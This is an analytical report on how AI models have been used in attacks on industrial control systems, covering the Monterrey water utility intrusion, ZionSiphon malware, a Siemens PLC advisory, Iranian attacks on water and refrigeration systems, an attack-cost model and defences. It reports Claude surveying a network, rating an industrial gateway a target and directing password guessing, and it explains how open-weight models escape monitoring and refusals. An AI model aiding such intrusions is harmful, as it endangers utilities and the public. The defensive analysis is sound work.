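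The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, run and correct the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Nearly all of this was ordinary IT work. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, for tasks such as collecting passwords, searching databases and moving between office computers. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, which came from public sources. But Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks, and it revised the program whenever something failed. AI was not always necessary. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit found that the attacker had broken into several of the campaign's victims by hand.

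The attack turned to industrial systems after the attacker told Claude to survey the utility's office network and Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. The gateway passes data between the plant's control systems and the office, and lets staff monitor and control equipment. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Within hours of getting access to the network, Claude had identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended attacking it.

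The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up lists of likely passwords. It then directed two rounds of automated guesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the OT network or even seen how the plant was running.

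So the attack ended within the first of the four layers, which is reaching the network. Claude never had to communicate with a PLC or work out what a pump did. Guessing passwords is an IT technique regardless of what the login page protects, so the only industrial skill Claude demonstrated was recognising the gateway. The attacker could probably have identified it by looking up the product's name, but had no reason to do so.

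That change is still worrying. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers work in IT than in OT, and that AI can now direct IT attackers towards industrial systems. The thief in this case came for customer records and would once have ignored the gateway, but spent time trying to get through it with Claude's help.

Some descriptions of the Monterrey attack go too far. Dragos refers to a "viable" route into OT, but the route did not work. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote that account, was more accurate when he told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had developed "plausible" access paths. The same article quotes Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that attackers no longer need specialised industrial knowledge. He may be right, but the Monterrey attack doesn't establish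 this, because it failed before it required much of that knowledge. Today's models might get further, though a more capable model has no special advantage in guessing a strong password.

### Malware written from guesses

Another case involves using AI to write an industrial attack in advance, without access to the plant. In April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware intended to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, partly by tampering with chlorine levels. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, Wylie argues that Darktrace and later coverage overstated the danger, and calls the malware a poor attempt to generate an industrial attack with a language model.

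ZionSiphon checks whether it has reached a desalination plant by looking for certain programs and folders. Wylie found that all of their names were fictional and that the model had probably hallucinated them. The model had apparently also hallucinated the location of the files that were supposed to hold the chlorine settings. Wylie estimates that, besides correcting the code, the attackers would need months of research into desalination and the particular victim, and probably an intrusion at the victim to collect the information.

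The model had the same problem as an attacker at Birch who has seen only Alder, but without even Alder's details to work from. It could describe in general terms what a desalination plant does, but it had no way to find out what this plant's engineers had called anything, so it made up plausible names. The agents in *PLCBench*, by contrast, could try a value and watch the process respond. ZionSiphon is therefore good evidence that attacks written entirely from general knowledge are unlikely to work, but weak evidence about an agent already inside a plant.

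The malware may also be unrepresentative. Part of Wylie's evidence that a language model wrote the code is the kind of mistakes in it. AI-written malware that worked would contain fewer such clues, so the examples that analysts recognise as AI-written are probably worse than average.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

The clearest official statement that attackers are using AI against industrial equipment is the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026), a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. It describes reconnaissance and capability development aimed at Siemens controllers in the United States.

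The agencies reported that the attackers were looking for poorly protected controllers through services that catalogue internet-connected devices. They were using AI to write scripts from public information and free automation software, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Such a script can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The attackers were also using AI to revise their code quickly, and had read and written data in controllers. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The targeted equipment includes some safety controllers.

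The agencies infer that the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, since testing scripts on particular controller models would make later intrusions more reliable, and reading a controller's data would help the attackers understand a site before changing anything. But the agencies give several possible reasons for the write operations, including simply testing whether the scripts worked.

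The NSA and its partners did not name any attacker, victim or AI model, or say how many sites were affected. They reported no physical effects, and the advisory mentions accidents and damaged equipment only as possible consequences. The agencies also did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or compare the attackers' progress with what they could have done without it.

The reported activity reached the second layer, communicating with the controller, and perhaps the beginning of the third, understanding the process. Like earlier communication code, the scripts should work on similar controllers elsewhere. AI's contribution is hard to judge because the attackers built on free software that already handled the communication. AI may have saved a competent programmer an afternoon, or made the whole attempt possible for someone who couldn't program.

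Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, is more alarmed. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes him as saying that the reported activity is the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done." This is true of crude disruption, since an attacker who can write to a controller can often stop it or lock out its operators, but the more precise attacks attempted in Kyiv and at the Saudi petrochemical plant went wrong in the second half.

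### The attacks on American water utilities

Meanwhile, Iran-linked attackers were causing real disruption with no reported use of AI. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April and updated on 22 July, describes a campaign that had disrupted controllers since at least March. The attackers used the manufacturers' engineering software to connect to internet-facing controllers. They copied the control programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and falsified the data on operator screens.

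At one American site, the attackers loaded a changed program that kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI and its partners also found changes that had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. To make these changes, the attackers had to understand at least part of a site's program, which they could study after copying it. This went further into the third layer than anything investigators have linked to AI in a real attack. The agencies did not report how the changed program affected the process at the American site, but they noted disruption and financial losses in a few cases.

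The campaign took a long time to prepare. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 traced more than 65 machines used by CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 Unitronics attacks, on rented servers in Europe. It found that one of these machines gained software for an additional kind of industrial system each month from March to June 2026. The group could have expanded this quickly without AI, because anyone can install a manufacturer's engineering software, and the group used no malware.

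The attacks on water utilities in late July were cruder and more widespread. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which left staff unable to monitor or control their equipment. The damage depended on what each controller did and whether staff could run the plant by hand.

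*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes the effects in Braham, Minnesota, where an operator found the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly told people to boil their water.

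By early August, utilities in at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA found no significant disruption to water service overall. A hundred targets would be about one in 1,500 of the country's water and wastewater systems. But Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

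No public source ties these attacks to AI, and the attackers had little need for it. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, called the targets "very low-hanging fruit" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), because small utilities had left controllers on the internet with default passwords. Many also used the same make of controller. The FBI noticed that outside firms had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers reuse what worked against one customer on others. At one organisation, staff found altered control programs at several sites.

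However, the lack of evidence doesn't rule AI out. A changed password on a victim's controller looks the same whether a person typed it or an AI-written script sent it. Investigators know so much about Monterrey because Gambit recovered the attacker's files. Without such files, or account records from an AI company, they would usually have to guess whether AI was involved. The public record could therefore miss a good deal of AI use, especially in simple attacks that leave little code behind.

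### Two campaigns that often become one

Responsibility for the July attacks is also uncertain. US agencies had not publicly attributed them by mid-August, although many experts and unnamed officials blamed Iran. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group called APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers. The FBI lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so the two may be the same group. Minnesota officials were not sure that a single attacker had carried out all the attacks.

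Some accounts also treat the Siemens activity as part of the same campaign. Anomali's *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026), a security company's bulletin, attributes it to CyberAv3ngers, although the agencies' August advisory does not name an attacker. The two campaigns could share an attacker, since the Iranian group had already targeted some Siemens controllers by July and the August advisory presents the Siemens activity as one part of a wider threat to PLCs. But the FBI had seen the July lock-outs only on Rockwell Automation controllers. To claim that Iranian hackers used AI to flood water works, one would have to combine the AI use described in one official document with the Iranian link in a second and the flooding in a third.

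A British incident is even less clear. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a power plant around the time of the American attacks. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were responsible for both. At that point the public did not know what kind of power plant it was, which devices the hackers had reached, or whether they had used AI.

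### Supermarket refrigeration and an Iranian group's AI servers

The most damaging attack since September came on 11 and 12 October 2026, when attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. A broader wave of attacks across Europe followed that month.

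Besides locking people out, these attackers changed a setting that governs the physical process, which had harmful effects at many sites. AI could have helped them learn which setting to change. An Israeli investigator told the American broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand industrial refrigeration quickly (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*). But Recorded Future, a company that has tracked the suspected group for about nine months, has not determined whether AI played any part.

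A test by the security company Claroty makes the idea plausible. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that the company had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on the same make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. This is a large saving on one part of an attack, but the figures do not cover breaking into a shop's network or checking that a change would do harm, and Claroty presumably had its earlier research to check the answers against. Such research is also mainly part of the cost of the first attack, *F* in the earlier formula. The cost of attacking each further shop, *a*, may already have been low without AI, because a defrost setting does much the same job in every supermarket.

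Recorded Future found signs that CyberAv3ngers is making AI part of its regular operations. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that hackers associated with the group had used to research industrial equipment and write scripts. Two years later, Recorded Future found signs that the group had set up software for using several AI models through one interface. It also saw communication between servers that probably belong to the group and servers hosting Claude. It has not linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks, and nobody has published what the hackers asked the models to do. The group probably has AI available, but the evidence doesn't show that AI carried out an attack.

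AI has gone further in ordinary hacking. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an AI system attacking known software flaws without human input. IntelFusions reports that nearly 3,000 servers were running an open-source AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself, double the number a month earlier. These findings concern hacking in general, so they are mainly relevant to how attackers reach an industrial network. They don't show that such an agent can navigate a plant's systems, and the server count doesn't measure successful attacks.

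The United States and Iran have been at war since 28 February 2026, and Tufts thinks geopolitics accounts for more of the rise in industrial attacks than AI does. "They've taken the gloves off," he told Sabin. Mueller has seen more probing of exposed industrial equipment but finds it hard to say how much of that is due to AI. The war and the spread of better models happened in the same year, so we can't separate their effects by counting attacks.

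### Does AI add anything new?

Dragos and the US agencies seem to disagree about how much AI adds to attackers' capabilities. In its account of Monterrey, Dragos concludes that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". The NSA and its partners describe AI-written scripts as an evolution in attackers' capabilities, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working industrial tools.

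Both could be right, because an old technique can become easier to use. Dragos itself found that Claude had reduced days or weeks of work to hours and supplied industrial knowledge the attacker lacked. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but already making common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. The number of sites an attacker can reach depends more on the time and expertise each attack takes than on whether the techniques are new.

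The agencies and Dragos disagree over how much industrial work AI can do. The agencies credit it with helping to produce working industrial tools. Dragos has published evidence that AI sped up the development of IT tools and identified a gateway, but its example of AI-written industrial malware, ZionSiphon, did not work. The difference is partly in what the code had to do. The Siemens scripts had to exchange data with a controller, using free software made for the purpose. ZionSiphon was supposed to change the chlorine level at a plant its author apparently knew little about. The agencies' view better fits the task of communicating with controllers, while Dragos' view better fits work that depends most on knowledge of a specific site.

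AI may also supply expertise to some people and save time for others. Claroty's specialists reported saving a lot of time with AI, while Forescout's did not. A beginner gains expertise from AI but may not notice when its output is wrong, as ZionSiphon's author apparently did not. The agencies do not say which kind of attacker they observed.

The evidence from Dragos and the agencies is hard to compare. Dragos published enough about Monterrey for readers to see where the attack stopped, but that is only one utility. The agencies may have seen many cases, some of them secret, but they published a conclusion without an example. They also wanted owners to take controllers off the internet, and for that purpose an exaggerated warning does less harm than a late one. Dragos has a reason to exaggerate threats because it sells industrial security, so its dismissal of ZionSiphon is somewhat more credible.

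Dragos' judgement may also be out of date. It covered the models available in the spring of 2026 and what Dragos had seen real attackers do. A few months later, GPT 5.5 did far more industrial work in *PLCBench*, though a patient human expert could have done all of it.

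## What decides whether an attack could scale to many sites?

AI could put many more sites at risk even if it only speeds up old techniques, because the number of sites an attacker can compromise depends on the resources each successful attack takes. An attacker can reduce these by using fewer resources per attempt or by succeeding more often. How far either is possible depends on the plants and their suppliers as well as on AI.

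### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker builds one method and tries it at many targets. Let *F* be the cost of building the method, *m* the cost of adapting it to one target, *p* the chance that it succeeds there, and *N* the number of targets. On average,

cost per success = (*F* + *N* × *m*) ÷ (*N* × *p*).

The attacker spends *m* on every target, whether or not the attack works, so the cost of each further site successfully attacked (*a* in the earlier formula) is *m* ÷ *p*.

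The table gives invented examples with 100 targets. Effort is measured in expert-days (one expert working for one day). None of the figures is an estimate for a real attack.

| Invented attack on 100 targets | *F* | *m* | *p* | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 8,100 | 80 | 101 |
| Cheap and unreliable | 100 | 4 | 0.3 | 500 | 30 | 17 |
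| Cheap, but defenders usually detect it | 100 | 4 | 0.03 | 500 | 3 | 167 |
| Bespoke, with AI building the method | 10 | 80 | 0.8 | 8,010 | 80 | 100 |
| Bespoke, with AI adapting it to each site | 100 | 8 | 0.8 | 900 | 80 | 11 |

The bespoke attack works at four sites in five, but it would occupy ten people for more than three years. The low-effort attack fails at most sites, yet it takes only a sixth as much work per success. The bespoke attack would take less work per success only if the low-effort attack's success rate fell below about 5%, as it does when detection cuts that rate to 3%.

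The last two rows show why it matters which part of the work AI speeds up. Cutting the expert time needed to build the bespoke method by nine-tenths saves the attacker about one expert-day per success, while the same cut in the time needed to adapt it saves 90 expert-days. The time Claroty saved on refrigeration research mostly affects *F*.

*F*, the effort of building the method, matters more when the equipment is rare. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there may be only 12 of a given system in the world. With 12 targets instead of 100, the low-effort attack takes 41 expert-days per success, 28 of them for building the method. Attackers used to have little reason to study such equipment. Wieczorek thinks this has changed, because work useful against only one organisation may now take "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. His figure is an interview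 remark rather than a measurement. If *F* does fall to almost nothing, rarity will protect a plant much less.

The better choice of attack also depends on the number of targets. With a single target, the bespoke attack takes an average of 225 expert-days per success, compared with 347 for the lower-effort attack. With three or more targets, the lower-effort attack takes less expert time per success. A government that wants to damage one particular uranium plant is therefore still better off with a bespoke attack, while a group that wants to disrupt any American water utilities can try the lower-effort attack on many of them and disrupt those where it succeeds.

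The model leaves out the risk of punishment and what a success is worth to the attacker. It also treats all sites alike, although real attackers look for easy ones first.

### How many sites can an attacker reach?

Internet exposure limits *N* for an attacker who doesn't want to work through a company's office network. Censys, a security company that scans the internet for industrial equipment, counted about 134,000 exposed hosts (internet-connected machines) worldwide in early 2026, including more than 40,000 in the United States (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). The worldwide total was up roughly 4% from 2024. A second company, Bitsight, saw no growth during 2025 (Umbelino, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, 2026). By either count, years of warnings have not reduced the total much. Hacking campaigns have also made little difference, according to Geller (*Internet exposure of AI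 tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, 2026).

The total number of exposed hosts can fall, however. Europe's share dropped from 36.5% to 32%, or about 4,000 fewer exposed hosts on these rounded figures. Censys suggests that new European security rules may have helped, though its data can't establish the cause.

Progress has been slow partly because researchers who find an exposed controller often can't tell whose it is. About 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often list only the telecoms company. A controller at a remote pump house may connect through a mobile modem that a contractor fitted years ago, and the utility may not know the modem is there. In July, attackers usually targeted controllers with this kind of direct modem connection, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. CISA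 urged even utilities with mature security to check their outside connections for such modems.

In July, attackers targeted about a hundred American water systems, far fewer than the 40,000 exposed hosts, so they had probably not run out of targets. The comparison is rough, because one site may have several hosts and many hosts may control nothing important. A ready-made method also works only on the equipment it was written for, and the 40,000 hosts fall into much smaller groups by equipment. An AI agent that can handle several makes of controller, as the best model in *PLCBench* did, could find targets in all of these groups.

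### What makes each further site cheap?

Shared controllers lower *m* at the communication layer. Shared integrators can lower it further, a possibility the FBI raised in its July warning.

Attackers can also get site-specific knowledge from a supplier. In late August 2026, SC Media reported that attackers had leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities. A new ransomware group claimed responsibility and said it wanted money. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said the files included system designs and particular customers' configurations. In the Alder and Birch example, this would be like finding Birch's address list before attacking Birch. Breaking into the supplier adds to *F* but reduces the work needed at each customer. An AI model could sort through 850,000 files much faster than a person could. SC Media does not link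 the leak to any later attack on a utility. Configurations go out of date, but many small utilities rarely change theirs.

A supplier's remote-access platform could be more valuable to an attacker than the supplier's files, because it may connect directly to hundreds of sites. A shared platform also makes it more likely that every site is compromised at once. Suppose an attacker has a separate 30% chance at each of 100 sites. The attacker will usually compromise between 20 and 40 of them, and has almost no chance of compromising all 100. If all 100 instead depend on one platform that gives control of every site, and the attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into it, the attacker will compromise either all 100 or none. The average is 30 sites in both cases.

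Public documentation lowers both *F* and *m*, and AI makes it more useful to attackers by reading it quickly. Manuals describe how a controller communicates, and a software update that fixes a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Industrial equipment may be harder to study than Firefox. But browsers usually update within days, while a plant may wait months for a planned outage, so an exploit would stay useful for much longer. Controllers that the manufacturer no longer supports never get the fix.

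Once an agent does most of the technical work, human supervision may become the largest part of *m*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the AI fees for a long run on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is less than the price of one hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. In an eight-hour day, one expert can cover 16 sites if the agent needs half an hour of attention at each, but only two if it needs four hours, as an agent doing work like Forescout's easily might.

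An attacker could also leave the agent unsupervised and accept more failures. Suppose this cut *m* in the cheap attack from 4 to 0.5 expert-days and *p* from 0.3 to 0.1. Each success would then take slightly less expert time, 15 expert-days instead of 17, but only ten of 100 attempts would succeed, leaving 90 failures that people could notice.

### What changes the chance of success?

Process feedback raises *p* by letting an attacker see what a command did. Agents in *PLCBench* did better with more detailed readings, and that improvement would cut the cost per success by almost a third if everything else stayed the same. Many exposed controllers give an attacker less feedback than the laboratory did. For example, a controller at a pump house may report the pump's speed but not whether the town still has water.

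Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. The July lock-outs cut staff off from their controllers but did not always interrupt the service. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, they disconnected the controllers from the mobile network and ran everything manually until they had resolved the breach. Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems, and officials said all nine were operating safely. The attacks did not stop the water at these sites, but they may have succeeded at most of them if the attacker wanted to lock staff out or get into the news.

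Low-effort attacks fail often, and each failure may warn the remaining targets. Suppose the low-effort attack in the table works at 30% of sites until word spreads and at 3% afterwards. If an attacker tries all 100 sites one after another and word spreads after the twentieth, about eight attacks succeed, at about 60 expert-days per success. Stopping after the twentieth site would give six successes, at 30 expert-days each. Attacking all 100 sites before anyone can warn the others would keep the effort to 17 expert-days per success.

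Attackers therefore have a strong reason to hit many sites at once, as they did in Poland and Minnesota. The FBI published its warning on 30 July, four days after the Minnesota attacks began, and by then utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. AI agents make simultaneous attacks easier, because an attacker can start a hundred copies of an agent faster than they could hire a hundred experts.

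Preparing many sites in advance makes discovery more likely. If staff at each of 100 sites have a 2% chance of noticing the preparation, there is an 87% chance that staff at one or more of them will notice. This is a particular problem for an agent that learns by experimenting on a live process. It can wait until the day of the attack to experiment, but then it has to learn how each plant works before warnings spread. An attack that just locks people out requires hardly any experimenting.

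Discovering an attack at one site can end a campaign only if staff recognise it as an attack and report it, and somebody warns the other targets. Warning them is difficult when nobody knows who owns the exposed controllers.

### Many small disruptions or one regional failure

A regional failure, meaning the loss of an essential service across a large area, usually happens only when attacks coincide, the sites physically depend on one another, and recovery is slow. A hundred successful attacks would therefore not necessarily cause one.

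The effect of timing is easy to calculate. On average,

sites out of action at once = successful attacks per day × days to recover.

If an attacker disables 100 water works over 30 days and each recovers in a day, only about three are out at a time, so neighbouring towns can lend staff and the state can send bottled water. If each takes ten days to recover, about 33 are out at a time. If the attacker disables all 100 on the same night, the region loses them all at once, at least briefly.

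Even then, residents may not notice. ASIS International reports that staff in Braham, the Minnesota town where the treatment plant's pump stopped, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. If attackers hit a hundred towns like Braham on one night, the taps would probably keep running as long as every town had a good backup and someone who knew how to use it.

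A shared integrator could make an attack easier to spread and recovery much slower. Suppose 30 towns each have two days of stored water and depend on one integrator, whose only technician needs half a day to repair each controller. The technician can finish four towns before their water runs out. The other 26 run out unless staff can work the pumps by hand, and the last waits 15 days for a repair. Physical damage would also prolong recovery, because a new pump may take months to arrive, but it's much harder to cause than a lock-out.

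Most waterworks don't depend on their neighbours, so stopping a pump in one town usually doesn't affect the tank in the next. There are exceptions, such as towns that buy treated water from the same plant. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to McLaughlin.

Electricity supply has to match demand across the whole grid at every moment. If enough generation disappears suddenly, protective equipment may disconnect customers and other power plants that nobody attacked. The amount of generation lost therefore matters more than the number of sites attacked. CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 of the wind and solar farms attacked in Poland would not have destabilised the national grid, but losing a few very large power stations at a bad moment might.

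A regional failure might therefore not require an attack that scales. If one plant serves a million people, the attacker has only one target, and a bespoke attack is cheaper on the figures above. AI could help an attacker study such a plant, but that would improve the bespoke attack rather than make it generalisable.

No public evidence shows that AI has made a regional failure more likely. The NSA and its partners list cascading effects across connected systems among the possible consequences of attacks on Siemens controllers, but describe no actual case. AI agents could help attackers most with timing their attacks. They can't make separate water systems depend on each other, and they have not yet been shown to cause lasting damage that would slow recovery.

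Many small disruptions can together do serious harm. According to the FBI, untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes when a water system loses pressure, so even a short interruption can lead to a boil-water notice. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials had no evidence after the July attacks that drinking water had become unsafe. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that the attacks looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". If he is right, the attackers may have held back, so the limited damage in July is not a reliable guide to what a second campaign would do.

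### Who would have the capability?

If AI reduces the work needed to attack each site, it matters who can use the models capable of this. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers, where they can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. These safeguards are imperfect, as the Monterrey intrusion showed. Most of them don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can run these models privately and train them to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall them.

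Open-weight models are several months behind closed models in hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

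When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. On *PLCBench*, which tests industrial skills, GPT 5.5 succeeded more than seven times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that AISI placed about five months behind the frontier on short tasks.

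That gap may not last long. AISI tested GPT 5.5 in April 2026 and found one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match GPT 5.5 between August and November 2026, so a downloadable model with similar skills may already exist. AISI cautions that its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump, and a model could catch up in ordinary hacking but not in attacking industrial controllers. Nobody appears to have published *PLCBench* results for the newest open-weight models.

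Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a cyber-range run costing about $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A weak model at that price can make up for its failures in a laboratory by retrying dozens of times. Low fees help less at a real plant, where each failed attempt may alert somebody, so an attacker has reason to pay more for a reliable model.

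Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that AI's offensive skills can no longer be restricted to trusted users, so there is little point in debating who gets access to models such as Mythos Preview. This goes too far if restrictions give defenders several months to prepare, which is how AISI describes the gap. But industrial operators replace equipment slowly, so in that time they could take a controller off the internet but probably couldn't replace it.

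Access to a model is of little use to someone who can't direct it, and the evidence on how much skill that takes has changed quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests at the research organisation RAND. In the first, people had up to eight hours to solve hacking exercises with the help of chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises, even among participants with some security background. In the second, the researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a program froze.

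These results probably exaggerate what a novice could do to a plant. No novices took part in the second round, so it doesn't show how often a novice would set the agent a bad task or believe a false report of success. The exercises had weaknesses for the agent to find, and nobody was defending them. They also didn't involve industrial equipment, so the results are relevant mainly to reaching the network.

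Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made on a target. Similarly, if a utility has not fully cleaned up after an intrusion, a second, unrelated attacker could find much of the work already done.

Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security company Finite State, told Alspach in an interview that he expects AI mostly to increase the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks". This fits the cost model, since a beginner with an agent can tolerate a low success rate but not months of work on one plant. The spread of open-weight models is also more likely to lead to a growing number of small disruptions than to a regional failure, because separate groups of beginners have no reason to attack at the same time.

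## Which defences still hold if attackers can learn each site quickly?

If an attacker already had Birch's drawings, address list and control program, some of the plant's defences would be nearly worthless and others would work as well as before. Cryptographers have used a similar test since the 1880s, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The test now suits industrial plants too, because AI agents can recover much of this information about a plant during an attack.

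The defences in the table would still hold if attackers could learn each site quickly, but obscure protocols and undocumented addresses would not. These still slow some attackers, since most of the models in *PLCBench* failed against controllers C and D. However, one good tool for a protocol would remove that obstacle at every plant using the protocol.

| Defence | Layer it acts on | What it stops, even if the attacker knows the plant | Main difficulty |
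|---|---|---|---|
| No internet exposure; separate networks | Reaching the network | Contact with the controller | Staff and contractors need remote access |
| Authentication | Communicating with the controller | Commands from anyone without a valid key or password | Old equipment; managing the keys |
| Limits on permitted commands | Communicating with the controller | Dangerous commands from a valid user | Engineers must define safe commands for each plant |
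| Independent safety equipment | Physical effect | Dangerous states that the designers foresaw | It may stop the plant |
| Physical limits | Physical effect | Harm beyond what the equipment can do | Expensive to add to an existing plant |

None of these defences protects the third layer, understanding the process, because defending that layer means keeping facts from the attacker. Hiding detailed readings, for example, made no difference to GPT 5.5's results. Operators should therefore assume that a capable attacker will understand the process, and should focus on defending the other three layers.

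### Keeping attackers away from the controller

Taking controllers off the internet is the best-supported defence, because the July attackers mostly got in through direct modem connections. It is also cheap if the owner knows the connection exists. The NSA and its partners warn that owners who rely on integrators or other outside firms may not know their controllers are exposed.

Most plants still need some connection to the outside. For historians, the agencies recommend one-way gateways, which let data out but nothing back in. Alder's office would still receive its daily volumes, and an intruder in the office network couldn't send anything to the plant through that link. The contractor who fixes faults remotely needs a two-way connection. Alder could switch it on only when staff request a repair, and require another proof of identity besides the password.

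Dividing the plant's own network helps too. According to SANS, a training organisation summarising Dragos' findings, intruders on undivided networks moved quickly from entry to impact, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at well-structured sites. The investigators published no figures to support this judgement. Not every boundary is enough, since the models in the Booz Allen tests that Townsend described soon got through to the industrial controls.

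John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that this sort of advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He says some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. His objection is fair for a refinery whose systems have become interconnected over decades. A small water works could unplug a modem in an afternoon, but somebody would then have to drive to the pump house whenever there was a fault, and the town may have fitted the modem because it couldn't afford those visits.

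### Making the controller refuse

Authentication can stop an attacker from using Birch's pump command even if they know its address. In one common method, the sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the controller rejects any message whose code doesn't match.

Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years, but most of the industry has not adopted them, CISA noted in guidance covered by MeriTalk. CISA asked operators why, and WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) lists the obstacles as cost, complexity and operational risk, rather than a lack of technical solutions. Nearly every operator named the work of managing digital certificates, which prove a device's identity, according to BlackBerry's *Securing operations vs operators*. An expired certificate could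 lock staff out of a pump, which may seem more likely than an attack to operators of a plant that runs day and night.

Operators can keep an old controller and put a gateway in front of it to check the messages. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that the gateway protects only the traffic it covers, so an intruder who gets between the gateway and the controller can still send commands.

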